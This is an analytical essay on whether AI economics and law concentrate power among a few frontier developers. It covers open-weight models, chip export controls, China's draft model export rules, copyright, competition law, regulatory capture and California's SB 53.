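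Being able to leave a provider can also help customers who stay. Alderson borrows from the theory of contestable markets, which holds that even a monopolist behaves competitively if customers have a cheap and credible alternative. Dozens of companies host open-weight models, generally for less than 10% of the frontier price per token. Strictly, the theory assumes that a newcomer can enter the market with almost no unrecoverable costs, and Alderson acknowledges that this is far from true of frontier training. It is closer to true of hosting, because a newcomer can rent chips and download the model.

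The alternative sets a limit on what a closed developer can charge:

highest price = price of the open model + value of the better answer to the buyer

If an open model summarises a report for $2 and a better summary is worth an extra $1, nobody will pay more than $3 for the closed model. If a company is bidding for a competitor and better analysis is worth an extra $50,000 to it, the limit rises to $50,002. Open weights therefore protect ordinary users from high prices much better than they protect people whose success depends on having the best model.

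### Inspection by outsiders

Outsiders can examine an open model without permission, and they don't need many chips to do it. One university can find a hidden bias and publish it. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warns that restricting powerful models could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society. People without access would have to rely on those with access to tell them what the models could do.

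Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, share the concern about secrecy but doubt that open weights solve it. Weaker open models would avoid the safety problem but leave power with the companies that have the strongest models. The most capable open models would need talent, data and compute that few organisations can afford, and a government that restricts closed models would probably not allow their release. They propose new public-interest institutions that work at the frontier, train independent experts and have secure access to closed models' internals. This would let outsiders inspect the models that matter most, but it would not make it easier for customers to leave their provider.

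### Cheap copies of scarce skills

Pope expects AI to concentrate power, but he calls one opposing argument, from the economics writer Noah Smith, extremely good. Once a model has learned a skill, giving one more person access to that skill costs very little. A rich company can hire hundreds of excellent lawyers or programmers, and this advantage shrinks if everyone else can get similar help cheaply.

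In 2023 Smith wrote on his blog, Noahpinion, about several early experiments with AI. When customer support workers got an AI tool, the least skilled fifth resolved 35% more problems an hour, while the most skilled did not improve. In a writing experiment, access to ChatGPT removed about half of the initial inequality between participants. On law exams, GPT-4 greatly improved the weakest students' results and worsened those of the best. Smith compared generative AI to a steam shovel, which replaces muscle and so makes strength less valuable.

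A reader objected that these were contrived tasks with low stakes, and that in real competition AI would multiply people's existing advantages. The experiments also gave each person a single assistant, so they don't show what happens when a law firm gives every lawyer a thousand agents. Smith allowed for this possibility in the same article, writing that owning large numbers of GPUs might make a comeback as a source of wealth.

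### One good copy or many

Whether extra copies help depends largely on how hard the task is. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and it is easy to recognise a success. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the small organisation can make 10 attempts. OpenAI's fleet, with 218,000 times as many chips, could make 2.18 million in the same time.

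| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 10 attempts | 2.18 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | over 99.9% | practically 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | practically 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 89% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000001% | 0.2% |

On the easiest task, the larger fleet has no useful advantage. Its advantage is overwhelming on tasks where success is rare but within reach, such as finding an obscure software flaw or a promising drug. On the hardest task, both fleets are likely to fail, and a better model would help more than extra copies. The table exaggerates the benefit of more copies because it treats their attempts as independent, when copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

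Most everyday uses are like the first row, and for these, open weights do spread power. Someone who wants to understand a lease, translate a letter or learn algebra needs one good copy of a model, and that copy is just as useful to them if a company has a million.

In a contest, the value of a result depends on what the other side has. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* gives hacking, financial trading, lawsuits, fraud prevention and advertising as examples. If attackers use a very powerful model, defenders need one that is at least as good, so neither side can settle for a cheaper one. Noah Smith expects this to make a few developers very rich. Similarly, if two trading firms each run ten times as many agents, neither may gain on the other, but the owners of the chips collect ten times as much from both.

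Adding more agents doesn't always help win a contest, though. A landlord with a thousand agents could search every earlier judgment for a precedent, but the judge will read only so many pages, and a tenant with one good agent may find the few strongest arguments. An advertiser can generate a million messages, but people have limited attention. Chips matter most in contests without such limits, as in software security, trading, weapons development and AI research. In those fields, Amodei's argument is much stronger than the case for open weights.

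### What half a year is worth

Equal weights are themselves an assumption, since the best open-weight models are about half a year behind the best public ones. For someone who wants help with a lease, that means last winter's quality of advice, which may be perfectly adequate. In a contest, the cost depends on how quickly the opportunity disappears:

share left = 0.5^(lag ÷ half-life)

The half-life is the time the leaders take to use up half of what remains. If they are searching a piece of software for flaws and find half of the remaining ones every year, a follower who arrives six months later still has 71% of them to find. If the half-life is two months, only 12.5% are left. Faster progress and more chips both shorten the half-life, so the same lag leaves less for the follower. The leaders usually progress faster and have more chips.

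Some advantages, such as a patent, a loyal customer or a military victory, also last after the follower catches up. By the time the follower has today's frontier model, the leaders have a better one, so the follower is at a disadvantage again with each generation.

The lag also gives people time to prepare. Astral Codex Ten argues that if closed models are safe and open ones are dangerous, the closed models will have about six months to warn people and help them plan. Anthropic similarly held back Mythos so that defenders could look for software flaws first. A shorter lag would give the public powerful models sooner but leave defenders less time.

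### Spreading the means of harm

The main objection to open weights is that criminals can download them too. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and close accounts, but anyone can retrain an open model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft's letter replies that defenders get the same model, and that many teams can use it at once to find and repair weaknesses.

This reply is fairly convincing for software. A programmer who fixes a flaw can send the patch to millions of machines, and large defenders usually have more chips than criminals do. But many organisations install patches slowly or never, and a criminal needs to find only one such organisation. Anthropic argues that biology favours attackers more strongly. A sufficiently capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, whereas vaccinating a population takes years even when everything goes well. More intelligence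 can speed up vaccine design, but people still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to patients.

An Astral Codex Ten essay expects governments to act before misuse becomes catastrophic. Politicians resist paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly after a small one, so the first serious AI-assisted attack would probably lead to a ban. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and AI would presumably make them twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. The main weakness in this reasoning, which the essay acknowledges, is that such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there may be no small attack to serve as a warning before a catastrophic one.

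The distinction between one copy and many also applies to criminals. If an attack requires enormous numbers of agents, a small group with open weights can't do much, and well-equipped defenders have the advantage. If one copy is enough, a shortage of chips won't stop the attacker. But one copy is also enough for most of the uses in which open weights make ordinary people more independent, so limiting access to chips can't separate those uses from attacks. Testing a model for particular dangers before its release might, and Amodei and many of his opponents could agree on that much. A delay for testing keeps people dependent on closed models for longer, but a developer can end it, which is easier to correct than a release because weights can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded them.

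## How much of the concentration comes from law

Governments already influence who can build and run AI models through export controls, copyright, competition law and safety rules. Amodei wrote in August that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons that have "nothing to do with regulation". Even if he is right about that tendency, law could still account for much of the concentration that exists today.

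### American controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 7, 2022, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). For years the rules covered physical exports but not remote use, so a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia. On November 16, 2026, the Trump administration moved to close this gap (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements because the US government thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up elsewhere.

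These controls push power towards American companies. They are a large part of the reason China has so few of the chips that scaling laws make so important, and they help explain why Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI compute. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, though Chinese developers are finding ways around them. Amodei supports the controls because they help America keep that lead.

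If the United States lifted the controls, chipmakers could not immediately produce many more chips, so Chinese companies would mostly bid against American ones for the existing supply. The world might then have seven or eight well-equipped developers instead of five. The controls therefore seem to affect which countries' companies lead more than they affect how many companies can.

They may also encourage open weights. If Ball is right that a shortage of chips is one reason Chinese developers publish their models, some of those developers might keep their weights private once they could buy all the chips they wanted.

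### China's draft controls on models

On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gives models trained on sensitive national data as an example of a banned technology. For other models, *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an explanation by 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, mentions thresholds of 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion weights and a place among the world's ten most capable models.

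Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so it is over the second threshold. But the draft does not cover models already published, and future open releases would get automatic licences, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

Under the draft, a Chinese company could let foreigners use a restricted model through its website, app or API without an export licence, but installing the same model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export. Hosted access, which leaves the operator in control of the model, would then be the easiest way to sell a Chinese model abroad.

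So far the effect has been small. While the government prepares the final rules, China's commerce ministry requires companies to register before they license a listed technology for use abroad or transfer its ownership (商务部, 2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered for open releases and overseas licensing by October 22. But The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is allowing companies to release the models while making clear that it could stop them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

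### Copyright and terms of use

Copyright mostly favours companies that can afford to settle. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Z.ai would have needed fourteen years to earn that much at its 2025 revenue. Rules on training data don't have to be this expensive, since the judge in that case had found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. But a small developer can't easily pay for years of litigation to find out what the law allows.

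The contract terms against distillation also favour the leaders, because they forbid one of the cheapest ways to catch up. They are hard to enforce, because the leading company has to discover who is copying. Copyright is little help, since American law generally doesn't protect machine-written text with no human author. A stricter law, which Amodei wants, would probably make open-weight models lag further behind. How much further depends on how heavily Chinese developers rely on distillation, which is unsettled. Such a law would concentrate power, but it might still be justified, since companies have less reason to pay for frontier research if others can copy the results.

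### Competition law and public computing

Competition law is supposed to disperse private power, but so far it has done little of that in AI. In 2024 and 2025 Britain's competition authority looked at Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It blocked none of them.

A stricter competition authority could stop a company like Google from buying a struggling rival, or forbid chip owners from denying competing developers access to computing power. These measures would make it less likely that five leading developers shrink to one, but they would do less to help a sixth emerge. If a court split OpenAI in two, each half would still need billions of dollars of research compute a year to stay at the frontier.

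An authority also has to be careful about what it counts as competition. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, warn that large technology companies can use openness to entrench their power. For example, a cloud company might give away a model in order to rent out the chips that run it.

Governments can also pay for compute themselves. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but that part takes effect only if the legislature funds it. Britain has a £1.1 billion AI hardware plan and a £500 million fund for its own AI industry, according to Kahn. The two British sums together equal about three weeks of Anthropic's current spending on compute.

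Public money goes much further when it is spent on running existing models. A server that can run Kimi K3 costs about $1 million over five years, so $1 billion would pay for roughly 1,000 such servers. Together they would have only about 1% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, but at the rate estimated earlier for a university, they could give 20 million people, about half of California's population, a few short answers a day.

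### The argument from regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries seek out regulation, and that the rules governing an industry are usually "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Established firms gain most from rules that keep competitors out. Stigler tried to show, for example, that American states set stricter weight limits for lorries where railways had more to lose from competition by road.

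Sacks uses the term "regulatory capture" in this sense. Kahn summarises the charge as Anthropic using fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. It is hard to know whether that is Anthropic's motive, but a rule can keep newcomers out whatever its supporters intended. If complying with a safety law cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its current rate, but 20% of the revenue of a company that takes in $100 million.

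Kahn accepts that large firms find it easier to comply with regulation, but points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about frontier AI, where there are only a few competitors and losing one would matter much more.

Jeremy Howard made the best version of the argument in 2023, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He worried that if developing frontier models required a license, a newcomer would need permission to build anything as good as the best existing model, and the board that gave permission might become the most powerful group in the world. Howard would instead regulate uses, by making people liable for harm they did with a model and requiring anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it.

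Howard also thought limits on training compute would be unenforceable, because volunteers could train models together on gaming cards. So far, volunteers have come nowhere near training a frontier model this way. If anything, this strengthens his objection to licensing, because a developer without a licence could not easily get around the licensing requirement.

China has something close to the system Howard feared. Since 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. Companies had registered about 300 services by the end of 2024, so official approval does not have to reduce a market to a few firms, though most of those services were far behind the frontier. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a central goal of China's AI rules is to control information, and that is close to the kind of power Howard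 did not want a board to have.

### What SB 53 requires

Amodei replies that Anthropic supports rules that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. He gives SB 53 as an example and writes that it "completely exempt[s]" companies below $500 million in revenue. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has two thresholds. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

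| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | yes | yes, with summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | yes | yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | yes | yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | no | yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | no | yes |
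| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | no | yes |

"Completely exempt" is therefore too strong. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, 10^26 operations cost about $160 million, which a well-funded start-up with hardly any revenue could spend. But such a start-up would have only light duties, and a developer that stays below 10^26 operations has none, whatever its revenue. Kimi K2.5 used about a seventeenth of that.

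SB 53 does not require a licence or let an official block a model, so Howard's main objection doesn't apply to it. It also does little to slow down the leaders. The maximum penalty for a violation equals eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

An analysis for the California Assembly lists changes that legislators made to the law to address opponents' concerns, including raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping independent audits. The higher threshold helps medium-sized developers and dropping the audits helps the largest, but neither change keeps newcomers out.

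Amodei also supports stricter testing for frontier models than for weaker ones. If testing delayed only the leaders' releases, followers would have more time to compete for customers. But the leaders could still use their new models internally, including for research, unless the rules restricted that too. SB 53 requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use but does not limit it.

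### A pause on all the leaders or on half of them

Pope's examples show how much a rule's effect on the concentration of power depends on whom the rule covers. He expected a pause on all the leading laboratories to disperse power, because others could catch up. He expected a pause on half of them to concentrate it, because the other half would pull ahead.

Suppose four developers are level and a fifth is six months behind. If all four stop for six months, the fifth can catch up, and five companies share the frontier. If only two stop, the other two get six months ahead, and the frontier has two companies instead of four. But the fifth might not catch up completely, since it would have no new frontier models to learn from. The four might also spend the pause buying chips, which would help them get ahead again.

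The June order against Fable 5 was closer to the second kind of pause. It kept one company's best models off the market for more than two weeks while OpenAI could keep selling its own. Amodei's preferred version of *Pacing the Frontier*, which would slow the best models but not those catching up, is closer to the first. But an American law could not impose it on developers in China. If only American companies slowed down, power would become less concentrated between the two countries, which is what Sacks fears from an American regulator.

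Pope also guessed that slower progress in hardware would disperse power, because large organisations benefit most from better chips. American export controls slow access to hardware for only some countries, so they work more like a pause imposed on only half the actors.

### The United States and China compared

If law were the main cause of concentration, we would expect countries with different laws to have very different AI industries. The United States has no general federal law on AI. China has no comprehensive AI law either, and according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, it had published no official draft of one. But China has had binding rules on recommendation algorithms and AI-generated content for years, and in July 2026 it introduced measures on AI ethics, agents and human-like AI. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao describes these measures as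 a move from broad principles to detailed rules.

Even so, a handful of companies make the strongest models in each country. The clearest difference is that most of the Chinese companies publish their weights. Both facts fit the view that high costs limit the number of developers under either system, and that what developers do with their models depends more on business and policy.

But this is weak evidence, because two countries are a very small sample and they are not independent. Chinese developers learn from American models, and American law limits their supply of chips. The two countries might also have few strong developers for different reasons, such as scarce chips in China and expensive research in the United States. The comparison also cannot test laws that neither country has tried, such as a duty on chip owners to rent to all developers on equal terms.

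### What a change in the law would leave in place

Under most plausible changes in law, there would still be only a few frontier developers. Competition law can protect the existing rivals, and subsidies can pay for another one or two, but neither makes frontier research cheap. A limit on how fast all the leaders may advance could narrow their lead, but it would have to apply in both countries and to models that companies keep for themselves. Sharing servers would still save money, and every copy of a model would still have the same weights.

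Other parts depend much more on law. Without export controls, Chinese companies would have a larger share of the world's chips. Open-weight models could fall further behind if the United States managed to stop distillation, or if China stopped granting automatic licences. Legislators could also limit how long operators keep conversations and when they may refuse a customer. Amodei's phrase is a fair description of why so few companies can compete at the frontier, but it doesn't explain why the best-equipped ones are all American.
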